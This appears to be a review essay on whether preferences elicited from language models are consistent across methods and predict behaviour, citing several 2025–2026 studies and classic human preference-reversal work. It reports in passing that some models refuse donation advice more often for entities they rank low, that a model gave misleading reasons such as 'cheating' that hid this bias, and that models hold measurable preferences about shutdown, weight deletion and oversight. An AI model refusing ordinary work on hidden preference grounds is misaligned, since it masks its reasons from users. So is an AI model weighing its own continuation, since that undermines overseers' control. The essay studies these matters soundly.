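The researchers averaged each model's absolute errors. In their chart, these averages range from about 0.3 to 1.0, on a scale where most utilities fall between −3 and 3. Models with higher MMLU scores tend to have smaller average errors (a correlation of −0.87).

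The same trend appeared for "implicit lotteries", which describe an uncertain event, such as an upcoming election, without stating probabilities. This result is harder to dismiss than the one for cash gambles, because a formula couldn't supply the missing probabilities.

As with the convergence between models' utilities, part of the trend may just be a decline in noise.

The size of an error is also hard to interpret without knowing the gap between the prizes' utilities. The expected utility of a 50–50 gamble is halfway between the utilities of its two prizes, so any model that ranks the gamble between them has an error of at most half the gap. If the utilities are 0.6 apart, a model so cautious that it values the gamble the same as the worse prize has an error of only 0.3.

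The test also used a single method, since the models compared gambles in the same forced-choice format as everything else. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the test is therefore closer to one of internal consistency than of convergent validity. A different method would be to ask the model for the probability at which it is indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure.

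### Two ways of asking for a price

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of question. It studies software that reads a customer's description of what they want, asks a language model how much the customer would pay for various things, and uses the answers to choose on the customer's behalf. The model's judgments are therefore about the described customer's preferences rather than its own.

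There were nine descriptions, three each for flights, apartments and hotels. One traveller, for example, wanted to keep the fare low and would accept a less convenient flight. The researchers asked six models two kinds of question about these customers:

- **Item question:** What is the most this person would pay for this item?
- **Exchange question:** Here are two items with their listed prices. By how much would the second price have to change to make this person indifferent between the two offers?

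If both kinds of answer come from one utility function, they must be consistent. Suppose a model says it would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another. A payment of $10 should then make it indifferent to exchanging the first item for the second. If it answers $4 instead, no utility function of this kind fits all three answers.

Listed prices complicate the arithmetic only slightly. Ford and colleagues assume that the utility of an offer is the item's value to the person minus its price. If the $30 item costs $25, buying it leaves the person $5 better off, and if the $20 item costs $18, buying it leaves them $2 better off. The price of the first item could therefore rise by $3 before they became indifferent. In general,

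change in second price = (second value − second price) − (first value − first price)

Ford and colleagues fitted a separate value for each item, with no restrictions on what it could be. They did not assume, for instance, that each extra hour of flying lowers a flight's value by the same amount, so a poor fit can't be due to a wrong theory of what makes a flight attractive.

The researchers measured the misfit by finding the values that came closest to all the answers. With the answers $30, $20 and $4, the best values are $28 and $22. These imply an exchange payment of $6, so each answer is off by $2. They report the square root of the average squared error, which here is also $2.

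### How large the misfits were

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the results. They then simulated how large the misfit would be if one set of values were correct and the answers varied only by chance. They tested each of the nine customers separately, with a significance threshold of 0.56% because they ran nine tests per model.

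Five of the six models failed the test for all nine customers. Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four.

The table shows the average misfit as a percentage of the listed prices. The last two columns come from a separate test, which compared the exchange answer directly with the difference between two item answers in 48 cases per model.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Significant disagreements | Opposite choices |
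|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

In dollars, the misfits were $8 to $18 for a flight, $38 to $142 for a month's rent and $104 to $247 for a night in a hotel. The flight and apartment figures arguably show rough agreement, since a 3% error in estimating what a stranger would pay is small, even if it is too large to be chance, but the hotel figures are much worse.

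Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest misfit for hotels. Its answers probably varied so much that even large gaps were hard to distinguish from chance, so its low failure count isn't a sign of consistency.

The hotel design was also the hardest to fit. It had only three rooms, so three numbers had to account for 23 averaged answers per customer, whereas for flights 19 numbers had to account for 38. If the inconsistencies were random, this difference would make the hotel misfit look about 1.3 times as large, far too little to explain the gap in the table. The extreme offers may matter more. Rooms rated 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars were each offered at $100, $550 and $1,000.

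An "opposite choice" means that the two methods favour different offers and neither result is likely to be due to chance. This happened in 19 of the 288 cases across all models (about 7%). In these cases, software that relied on one kind of question would book a different flight or hotel from software that relied on the other.

Ford and colleagues also tested consistency within a single kind of question. The payment for moving from a first offer to a third should equal the sum of the payments for moving from the first to the second and from the second to the third. Between 6% and 69% of these comparisons showed a significant discrepancy, depending on the model, but opposite choices were rare (7 of 576). Every model was less consistent between the two kinds of question than within one, as Campbell and Fiske would lead us to expect.

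Errors can accumulate even within one method. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split a single change, such as a larger apartment, into more and more steps. They compared each model's answer for the whole change with the sum of its answers for the steps. From two steps to sixteen, the average gap grew from 8% of the price to 36% for GPT-OSS 120B, and from 6% to 12% for GPT-5.5. These averages come from only four examples, and the gap didn't grow every time the number of steps increased.

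### Could wealth effects explain the gaps?

The $10 answer depends on a dollar being worth the same to the person however much they have already spent. Someone who has just spent most of their savings may care more about the next dollar, which economists call a wealth effect. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out wealth effects.

To estimate the size of the wealth effect, suppose the person has $3,000 and the utility of money is its logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less the richer they are. They would pay up to $30 for one item and $20 for the other, so the difference in value between the items equals the difference in utility between having $2,980 and having $2,970. If they already own the cheaper item and still have the full $3,000, they would pay up to $10.07 to exchange it for the other. The wealth effect raises the answer seven cents above $10, so it doesn't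 help explain an answer of $4.

Wealth effects could be larger for rent. Someone with $6,000 a month who would pay up to $2,500 for one apartment and $2,000 for another would pay $750, not $500, to get the first instead of the second if both were free. But if both cost $2,000, the person would pay exactly $500 extra, because that raises their total spending on rent from $2,000 to $2,500. The apartments in the study had listed rents, from $1,400 to $3,400 for the main offers, which should have reduced the effect. In four of the six models, the misfit was also smallest for apartments, where wealth effects should have made it largest.

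In some cases, a strict budget is a better justification for a mismatch between the item answers and the exchange payment. A traveller who can't spend more than $300 would pay $300 for either of two excellent hotels, so her item answers don't differ. But if both hotels cost $100, she may pay $50 extra for the better one. Like wealth effects, though, a strict budget makes the exchange payment larger than the difference between the item answers, not smaller.

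Some hotel comparisons could produce an error in the other direction. Suppose a customer would pay $300 for a five-star room and $40 for a half-star room. If the five-star room costs $100 and the half-star room $1,000, the price of the half-star room would have to fall by $1,160 for the two to be equally attractive, so the hotel would have to pay the guest $160 to stay there. A model that treats zero as the lowest possible price would answer $1,000. This error would reflect a misunderstanding of an odd question rather than unstable values. It might explain some of the large hotel misfits, but it can't explain the significant disagreements about flights.

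Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, so their results don't show that the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for. The results also don't show that a model lacks preferences, since a person with settled tastes can still make inconsistent guesses about someone else's. They matter most if elicited utilities are really estimates of what people want, because those estimates then depend on how the researcher asks for them.

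### Prices inferred from choices

Researchers can also infer a price from a model's choices, without asking for one. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models book hotel rooms for a user. In each of 240 choices, the model had to answer "A" or "B" to pick between two rooms that differed in price and in features such as the view, the floor and the cancellation policy. The features came from an earlier study of guests at a hotel in Hong Kong, so the researchers could compare the results with what people would pay.

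They fitted a logit model, which is similar to a Thurstonian model but calculates each room's utility from its features. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's utility and every extra HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the language model chooses as if the view were worth HK$300.

The choices of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded sensible prices, though these were generally higher than the human ones. Four smaller models did not yield sensible prices. They tended to choose the first room regardless of its features, and some of the fitted values implied that they preferred to pay more. The researchers left these models out, so the results show only that the method can work for large models.

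The inferred prices rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell when it described a student on a tight budget. Examples of expensive or cheap past bookings had similar effects. An assistant should adapt to its user in this way, so these shifts are not evidence that the measure is invalid. But they make it hard to interpret the prices from the plain prompt as the model's own, because that prompt also has the model decide for a user.

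Both hotel studies included Llama 3.3 70B, but Ford and colleagues collected only stated prices and Reusens and colleagues only choices. A direct test of convergent validity would be to ask the same model, for the same user and the same rooms, how much a harbour view is worth, and then check whether it books the room with the view whenever the extra charge is below that figure.

### Ratings and choices

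*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) directly compares models' ratings and choices for small sums of money. Models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They also chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble over the same outcomes. The questions were in the first person, so the answers were about the model (or the character it was playing) rather than about a user.

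When each rating took place in a separate conversation, the ratings barely responded to the amount. The researchers described them with the curve

rating = β × amount^ρ

where ρ is 1 if the rating is proportional to the amount. For nine chatbots, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. With a ρ of 0.2, winning £10 gets a rating only 1.6 times as high as winning £1.

Most of the models also gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 the highest possible rating on average, but rated losses of the same size only about halfway down the negative side of the scale.

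Gemini 3 Flash's choices didn't follow these ratings of feeling. On average, it rated wins of £2 or less at 76% of the maximum and losses of £6 or more at about −51%. If these ratings were utilities, it should accept a coin toss that wins £2 or loses £12, because the average of the two ratings is positive. But it was one of five models that mostly followed expected value, taking the gamble in no more than 10% of cases where the gamble had the lower average payout. In the choices of all nine chatbots, losses counted for between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as equal gains, so the extra weight on gains seen in the ratings had largely disappeared.

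The methods clearly disagree, but a third version of the task suggests where some of the disagreement comes from. Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the outcomes together in one prompt. Their ratings then looked much more like their choices. They were almost proportional to the amounts, with ρ between 0.87 and 0.98, and the models no longer rated gains more intensely than losses. A prompt that mentions only a £2 win gives a model little to guide its use of the scale, because the next question could be about 20 pence or a million pounds.

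Feelings also differ from preferences. Someone can expect to feel delighted by a small win and still turn down the gamble. Marks and Vollberg found that a model's own ratings didn't reliably explain its choices better than the amounts of money did.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which shares some researchers with *Utility Engineering*, provides more favourable evidence. The researchers had models compare conversations they had just had, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers. They separately asked for self-reports on individual conversations. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of such evidence, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models and agreed more closely in more capable models.

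A correlation of 0.47 is well above zero, but its implications depend on how reliable the measures are. The true scores would correlate at about 0.67 if each measure had a reliability of 0.7, but at only 0.52 if each had a reliability of 0.9. In the second case, the two methods disagree much more than noise can explain. The closer agreement in larger models could again be partly due to less noise.

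The Center for AI Safety researchers also searched for text and images that a model would choose over alternatives in forced-choice comparisons, then measured how these affected its self-reports and the tone of its replies. Both became more positive, even though the search had used only the choices. The researchers take this as evidence that the different measures reflect one underlying construct.

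An experiment of this kind is more informative than a correlation because it deliberately changes one measure and observes the others. But it doesn't show that what the measures share is preference. One of the winning texts describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and fresh bread, and cheerful text could make all of a model's answers more cheerful. In contrived comparisons, some models chose such a text over saving a human life. That suggests the search may have found inputs that exploit the forced-choice question, as well as inputs that affect whatever the measures share.

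### The same outcomes in five formats

Studies that use different methods usually differ in their models and outcomes too, so it is hard to know what causes their results to diverge. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the format. The 15 outcomes concerned the models themselves, such as being shut down, losing memories between conversations or doing repetitive work. Eight models faced each outcome in five formats, five times over:

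- The forced-choice prompt from *Utility Engineering*.
- A prediction of which option the model would choose.
- A game in which the model collects points but one option has a stated cost, described in numbers. The score is the cost at which the model gives up the points.
- The same kind of game with the cost described in words.
- A direct request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another.

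Similar formats gave similar rankings. The rankings from forced choices and predicted choices had a correlation of 0.99, and those from the two games, one with numbers and one with words, had a correlation of 0.86. But the ranking from forced choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with the ranking from the game with numbers, and −0.29 with the ranking from the game with words.

The negative figure may be an error. Hung had to write some of the wording for the game with words, and acknowledges that this wording could have reversed the direction of the scores. Each correlation also rests on only 15 outcomes, so the figure of 0.01 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.5. Even 0.5 would be far below the agreement we would expect if both methods measured the same preferences well. The games may partly measure something else, such as how strictly a model follows the instruction to collect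 points.

Hung estimates that 87.6% of the differences between models in how they rank the outcomes depend on the format. In simulated data where format had no effect, the same calculation gave 28% on average and never more than 44%. The estimate covers only five of the eight models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too many answers that Hung couldn't score.

This figure covers only the preferences that distinguish one model from another. It leaves out those that all the models share, although the five models ranked the outcomes in similar ways (their average rankings had correlations between 0.62 and 0.95). To measure how well a single model's ranking survives a change of format, we should include the shared preferences. If we do so using Hung's published variances, and leave out random noise, about 30% of the variation in a model's scores across the outcomes is common to the formats.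 Scores from two formats chosen at random would then have a correlation of roughly 0.3, however many times each question was repeated.

Repeating the same question therefore helps very little. With five formats, doubling the repetitions from five to ten raised the estimated reliability of a model's distinctive ranking from 0.35 to 0.38, whereas doubling the formats raised it to 0.52. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

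The models' differing attitudes to human oversight were consistent across formats, with a reliability of 0.89, but for four other outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, there was no detectable stable difference between models. This was a direct test of whether the standard forced-choice ranking reappears under other methods, and for the outcomes tested, it mostly did not. The study was one researcher's short project and needs replication with more outcomes and fewer missing answers.

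### Denying a ranking and then giving one

The most striking disagreement concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that language models deny ranking one group's lives above another's when asked directly, but their pairwise choices imply exchange rates that value some groups' lives more than others'. In one passage the paper says only that GPT-4o "may" deny this, so the denial is better treated as an observation than as a measured result. It is consistent with an experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

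Models also seem to avoid stating exchange rates about themselves. When Hung asked directly for the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, all of Claude Opus 4.8's scorable answers were exactly zero, as were 96% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But both models ranked these outcomes when they had to choose between them.

Mazeika and colleagues treat the choices as better evidence of the model's preferences. As with the "No preference" answers, though, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the model had a real ranking despite its denial or the forced choice produced one.

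GPT-4o's denial and its choices could also both be accurate. A manager can sincerely believe that all applicants deserve equal treatment and still favour some of them when reading their letters. A questionnaire about principles would measure the manager's belief but not this habit. If the same is true of GPT-4o, its denial and its choices measure different constructs, and "what GPT-4o values" could refer to either.

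Researchers could help settle the matter by asking GPT-4o in separate conversations how good it would be to save ten Americans and how good it would be to save one Japanese person. Neither question mentions a second country, so neither should prompt a statement about the equal value of all lives. If GPT-4o consistently rated saving the ten Americans higher, the ten-to-one rate would look like a product of the forced choice. Equal ratings would be harder to interpret, because models that rate outcomes in isolation may hardly respond to the number of lives saved.

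## Do the utilities predict what the model does?

The ranking of lives that researchers elicited from GPT-4o matters most if it affects how the model acts when people rely on it. If elicited utilities have predictive validity, they should predict behaviour outside the questionnaire.

### Open-ended questions

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They then measured the share of answers that named the option with the highest fitted utility. This share rose with MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.87) and passed 60% for the largest models. They conclude that larger models "increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions".

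These questions avoid some of the problems with forced choice. The model isn't given a list, so it can't favour option "A", and it has to come up with a painting on its own. But it is still answering a hypothetical question about what it would choose. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement between questions this similar is closer to evidence of reliability than of predictive validity.

Something other than a preference could also produce the agreement. A model might name the museum's most famous painting, and pick it in forced choices, only because it recalls that title first. It would still appear to be maximising a utility function.

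The claim that models "use" their utilities is causal, and another experiment in the paper could have tested it. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same forced-choice answers as their simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly to 90.6%. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of the open-ended questions before the training and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the retrained model still uses its utilities.

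A more informative test would look only at the questions where training changed which option had the highest utility. If the model's open-ended answers changed to match, those answers and the forced choices would probably share a cause. If the open-ended answers stayed the same, the utilities would describe only the forced choices.

### Writing for a reward

Zhou and Ackerman designed a test that looks much less like the questionnaire. They had seven models write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. If the utilities measure something that motivates a model, the model should write better when winning would fund an outcome it ranks highly.

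The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in the prize. Both prizes came from the same domain, one from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. For DeepSeek V3.2, for example, saving 60 people from Kenya was near the top of the country ranking and saving one person from Russia was at the bottom. The researchers wrote 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and domain, for a total of 8,400.

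Three small language models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, judged which text in each pair was better. They saw each pair in both orders, didn't know about the prizes, and could declare a tie. Zhou and Ackerman then ran three further comparisons, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

- **Effort:** one prompt added a plea to make the greatest possible effort. The prize in both was healthcare funding at a children's hospital.
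- **Role:** one prompt told the model that it was "world-class" at the task, and the other that it was "skilled". The prize was again the hospital funding.
- **Harm:** one prompt promised to fund something harmful, and the other mentioned no prize.

The table shows how often the first-named version won, leaving out ties.

| Task | High-utility prize against low-utility prize | Plea for effort against none | "World-class" against "skilled" | Harmful prize against none |
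|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 50.2% | 84.0% | 74.4% | 40.8% |
| Grant abstracts | 53.8% | 80.6% | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Incident reports | 52.7% | 80.7% | 55.1% | 46.9% |
| Translations | 47.9% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| Average | 51.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40.5% |

The high-utility prize made almost no difference. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes 50%, so the result is compatible with no effect. The judges declared ties in 54% of these pairs. The text written for the high-utility prize won about 24% of them and lost about 22%.

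Zhou and Ackerman also looked at each of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort had a clear positive effect in 25 of them, and the high-utility prize in none. This count is less sensitive than the average. Each combination had about 138 pairs without a tie, and after the correction for running 28 tests, the preferred prize had to win roughly 64% of those pairs for the effect to count as clear. A modest effect in one or two models could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a modest effect across all the models would have raised the average.

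### Checking for other explanations

The prizes may not have differed enough in utility. The average gap within a pair was 2.18, and the largest was 4.23, on scales where most utilities fall between about −3 and 3. Zhou and Ackerman estimated that each extra unit of gap raised the win rate by 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2.

That is not a reliable trend, but at the upper end of the interval, the win rate would be about 12 points higher for the widest gaps than for the narrowest. The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. One of the ten groups had to be highest, so this could be luck, but it would be worth repeating the experiment with only the most extreme prizes.

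The models still had room to improve, since the high-utility prizes did no better (winning 48.6% of the time) than the ordinary hospital prompt, which the plea for effort had beaten easily. Zhou and Ackerman also compared prizes of varying utility with a competition that had no prize. Higher utilities brought no reliable improvement, even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives.

Another possible reason is that the models wrote without reasoning first. Turning reasoning on made no difference, although the researchers tried this only for essays. Smaller checks on tasks with right and wrong answers also found no reliable benefit from the prizes. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% when offered a high-utility prize, 59.5% when offered a low-utility one and 57.3% when offered none.

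The result is striking because many of the pairs involved uncontroversial preferences. In three of the four domains, the prizes were numbers of people or animals saved, and the models had almost always ranked saving more of the same group above saving fewer. If the prospect of saving more lives doesn't lead the models to write better essays, there is little reason to expect a subtler preference between nationalities to do so.

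### Would a motivated model have written better?

A model might reasonably doubt that an unnamed sponsor will save 60 people from Kenya if it writes the best essay, and a promise it doesn't believe won't motivate it. In *do llms have desires*, an online discussion of the experiment, a commenter conceded that it is hard to raise the stakes of an essay task to human lives and keep it realistic. One of the researchers replied that they also had to avoid hinting at what they wanted, because models notice such hints and act on them.

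The models wrote worse texts when the same kind of implausible sponsor promised harmful prizes, which is some evidence that they took the promises seriously. But Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. Although they removed outright refusals from the results, that training may have made some of the remaining texts half-hearted. A model could react this way to the harmful wording without believing that the sponsor exists.

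It is also unclear how much the effect of the plea for effort reflects motivation. The plea made incident reports about 66 words longer and grant abstracts about 14 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. The models may have taken the plea as a request for a fuller, more elaborate style. The effect still shows that the judges could detect a difference, but a model that cared about the prize might not respond by writing more.

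A more basic objection is that a ranking can guide choices without affecting effort. A surgeon may hope her next patient is a child rather than a convicted murderer, and still operate equally carefully on both. Developers train language models to help with whatever task they get, which could have a similar effect. The models could then have real preferences that show only when they can choose.

Even if these objections hold, the results count against the stronger claim that utility maximisation shapes what models produce. Suppose a model believes the promise and wants to save as many lives as possible. If it isn't averse to effort, it should write as well as it can whether the prize is one life or 1,000. That would explain why the two essays were equally good, but not why a plea for more effort improved them, unless the plea worked only by telling the models what style to use. If the model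 is averse to effort, it should write a better essay for the larger prize, which didn't happen.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that its preferences act as incentives or affect its behaviour in other contexts. Their experiment supports the claim about incentives much better than the claim about other contexts, because they measured only how well the models did their tasks, and not other behaviour such as advice or refusals.

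### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied all three. They asked five leading models, which they don't name, to choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities that could receive donations, and used Elo ratings to turn the answers into a ranking. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

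In separate conversations, the researchers then gave the same models tasks that involved these entities, without telling them to act on their preferences:

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to give to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
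| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, the reverse in one, no clear relation in two |
| Refusing to answer those questions | More refusals for less-preferred entities in one model, the reverse in one, no clear relation in one; two never refused |
| Completing multi-step tasks to win money for an entity | No significant difference in any model |

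The effects on accuracy were tiny. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation for this model was 0.64, but that measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, not how much it rose.

The multi-step tasks were harder and included web research and hacking challenges. The researchers compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities. For the research tasks, this gave 1,325 attempts for each group, so chance alone could produce a difference of three or four percentage points. The test could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on reading questions, and Slama and colleagues acknowledge that it was underpowered.

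These results are compatible with those of the writing competition. Preferences may slightly affect performance in some models, but detecting the effect takes thousands of questions with clear right answers. Comparing pairs of essays is too imprecise to detect a change of less than one percentage point.

The results for advice are much stronger, partly because the advice question resembles the preference question. In both, the model has to pick one of the same two entities. The correlation with advice was even higher than the correlation between the two measures of preference. The researchers also acknowledged to the models that the decision was subjective, and used prompts that made them begin by agreeing to answer, because the models otherwise often refused.

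Donation advice still matters, because people ask for it and may follow it. But a model's belief that an entity does good work could lead it both to recommend the entity and to say it prefers it. Researchers could test whether the advice depends on the model's own preferences by trying to predict it from another model's ranking. If that ranking predicts the advice as well as the model's own ranking does, the rankings may only reflect the entities' reputations, which all the models have read about.

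Refusals resemble the preference question less, so their link with preferences is more surprising. However, the link might arise because the models both refuse to discuss controversial entities and rank them low. The reasons they gave for refusing fit this explanation. Three of the models cited a need to remain neutral in 27–30% of their refusals to compare their least-preferred entities, but in only 1–2% of refusals for their most-preferred entities, where they nearly always said that the decision was a personal one. Slama and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and probably reflect associations learned in training rather than the pursuit of a goal.

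Some of the reasons models gave for refusing also seem to have hidden the pattern. When the money would go to an entity it disliked, one model in the reading task was more likely to say that answering would be cheating. A user who got such a refusal could not know that the entity had affected it.

### Choosing where to go

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let models act on their preferences over a longer period. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about and collected the most common topics. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 preferred AI and creativity. They didn't fit utilities, so their study tests stated preferences in general.

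They then put each model in a text-based environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The model saw a preview of every room and could then move freely between the rooms and read any of the letters.

In some sessions, once the model had read four letters, it had to pay coins to enter a room. The room with its favourite topics cost 20 coins and the hostile room cost 2. In other sessions, it earned 2 coins for entering the room with its favourite topics and 20 for entering the hostile room. Each model had ten sessions of each kind. The table shows the approximate share of letters read from these two rooms, calculated from the published averages. A model that chose at random would read 25% from each.

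| Model | Room | No coins | Paying to enter | Earning coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Favourite topics | 43% | 36% | 33% |
| | Hostile letters | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Favourite topics | 56% | 28% | 25% |
| | Hostile letters | 13% | 26% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Favourite topics | 26% | 27% | 19% |
| | Hostile letters | 24% | 23% | 49% |

When coins weren't involved, the stated interests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 predicted what they read. Sonnet 3.7's stated interests didn't predict its reading, but they were also less pronounced. When asked what it would discuss with complete freedom, it mentioned its top topics about equally often.

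The results with coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung point out that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 still read most from the favourite room when it cost ten times as much as the hostile one. This is weaker evidence of a strong preference than it would be in an economic experiment with people, because the coins couldn't buy anything except entry, the models began with 200 of them, and nobody had given them a reason to save. Sonnet 4 also didn't realise that it could keep reading after paying once, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it had plenty left.

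The coins were still useless when the models could earn them, but both Sonnet models then read most from the hostile room. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly went in and out to collect more, and earned an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. The models may have treated a rising score as a goal the researchers had set. Something similar could explain why Hung found almost no correlation between models' forced choices and their behavior in a game where they collected points. A prompt that mentions points or coins may give the model an objective that overrides what it said it liked.

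Even without coins, the models were choosing between topics, as they had when the researchers asked about their interests. A tendency to produce text about consciousness could explain both their answers and what they chose to read. The behaviour still adds some evidence, because each model made a series of choices in a changing situation and could have gone elsewhere. Tagliabue and Dung think the agreement between answers and behaviour makes it possible in principle to measure some models' preferences, but they are unsure whether their own methods do so.

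### Playing games with others

Many decisions involve several goals at once and depend on what other people do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Axel Abels and colleagues tested whether preferences measured one at a time predict how models make such decisions. They gave models 15 standard tasks from behavioural economics and related fields. The tasks measure how much someone cares about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment.

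The models also played three games in which individual and shared interests conflict. In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In a collective-risk dilemma, they risk losing their money if the group contributes too little. In a common-pool resource dilemma, they take from a shared stock that can run out.

A player's moves in a game don't directly reveal her preferences. She may contribute because she cares about the other players, expects them to contribute in return, or hasn't thought about the later rounds. The researchers therefore fitted a utility function together with a description of how the model makes decisions. This description allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the previous move, and occasional random choices.

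The preferences measured by the standard tasks didn't consistently predict how the models played the games. But estimates fitted to one game helped to predict moves in the other two, so the models' behaviour in games had some consistency that the standard tasks didn't capture.

A model might express concern for others or the environment when a task measures only that concern, but put its own payoff first when the two conflict. If this is common, standard choice tasks will make models look more generous than they are in games. The tasks may also leave out a player's beliefs about the other players, which affect its moves even when its preferences stay the same.

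The three games also resemble one another more than they resemble the standard tasks. All involve repeated decisions and a partner, so a model may carry the same strategy from one game to the next. To show that the fitted utilities capture what a model values, researchers would need to use them to predict behaviour outside games too, such as the model's advice about sharing a resource.

### What this means for the ranking of lives

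The experiments suggest that elicited preferences predict what a model selects or recommends better than they predict how well it performs tasks. They predict choices best when the new decision closely resembles the original question, and become unreliable when a prompt introduces a score to collect or when several goals conflict. Preferences have had little or no measurable effect on the quality of assigned work.

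We therefore have little reason to expect GPT-4o to write a worse report because the report would benefit Americans rather than Japanese people. A bias in its recommendations is more plausible, for example when it advises a charity on which health projects to fund. None of these experiments directly tested whether GPT-4o's recommendations reflect its exchange rates, but a simple test would be easy to run.

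Researchers could test whether GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives by giving it grant applications that each state a country, a cost and the number of people the project would save. If it does, it should recommend a project that saves two people in Japan over an equally expensive one that saves ten in the United States. If it consistently recommended the American project instead, the ten-to-one exchange rate would have failed at the kind of prediction elicited preferences have been best at.

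## How do measures of human preference fare on the same tests?

Language models often give different answers when researchers change the method, and their answers only sometimes predict what the models do. To judge how serious this is, we need to know whether people do better. Human preferences fail many of the same tests. Psychologists and economists have studied this for over fifty years, mostly using gambles, illnesses and environmental damage.

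### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone offers you one of these bets:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared a safe bet with a long shot, both paying about $3.95 on average. They predicted that many people would choose the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the long shot. No utility function allows this, because the bet with the higher utility should be chosen and have the higher selling price.

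In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the two bets in each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time, and in 83% of those cases they asked for more money for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked for more money for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

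Careless answers can't explain these reversals. Suppose a share p of answers reflect a true preference for the safe bet under either method, and people make random errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that the results would then imply p(1 − p) = 0.295. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no combination of error rates fits the results. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed them.

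Lichtenstein and Slovic favour the explanation that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. When choosing, people have no such starting point and compare the bets feature by feature. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people bid higher for the long shot (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses strongly affected their choices but not their bids.

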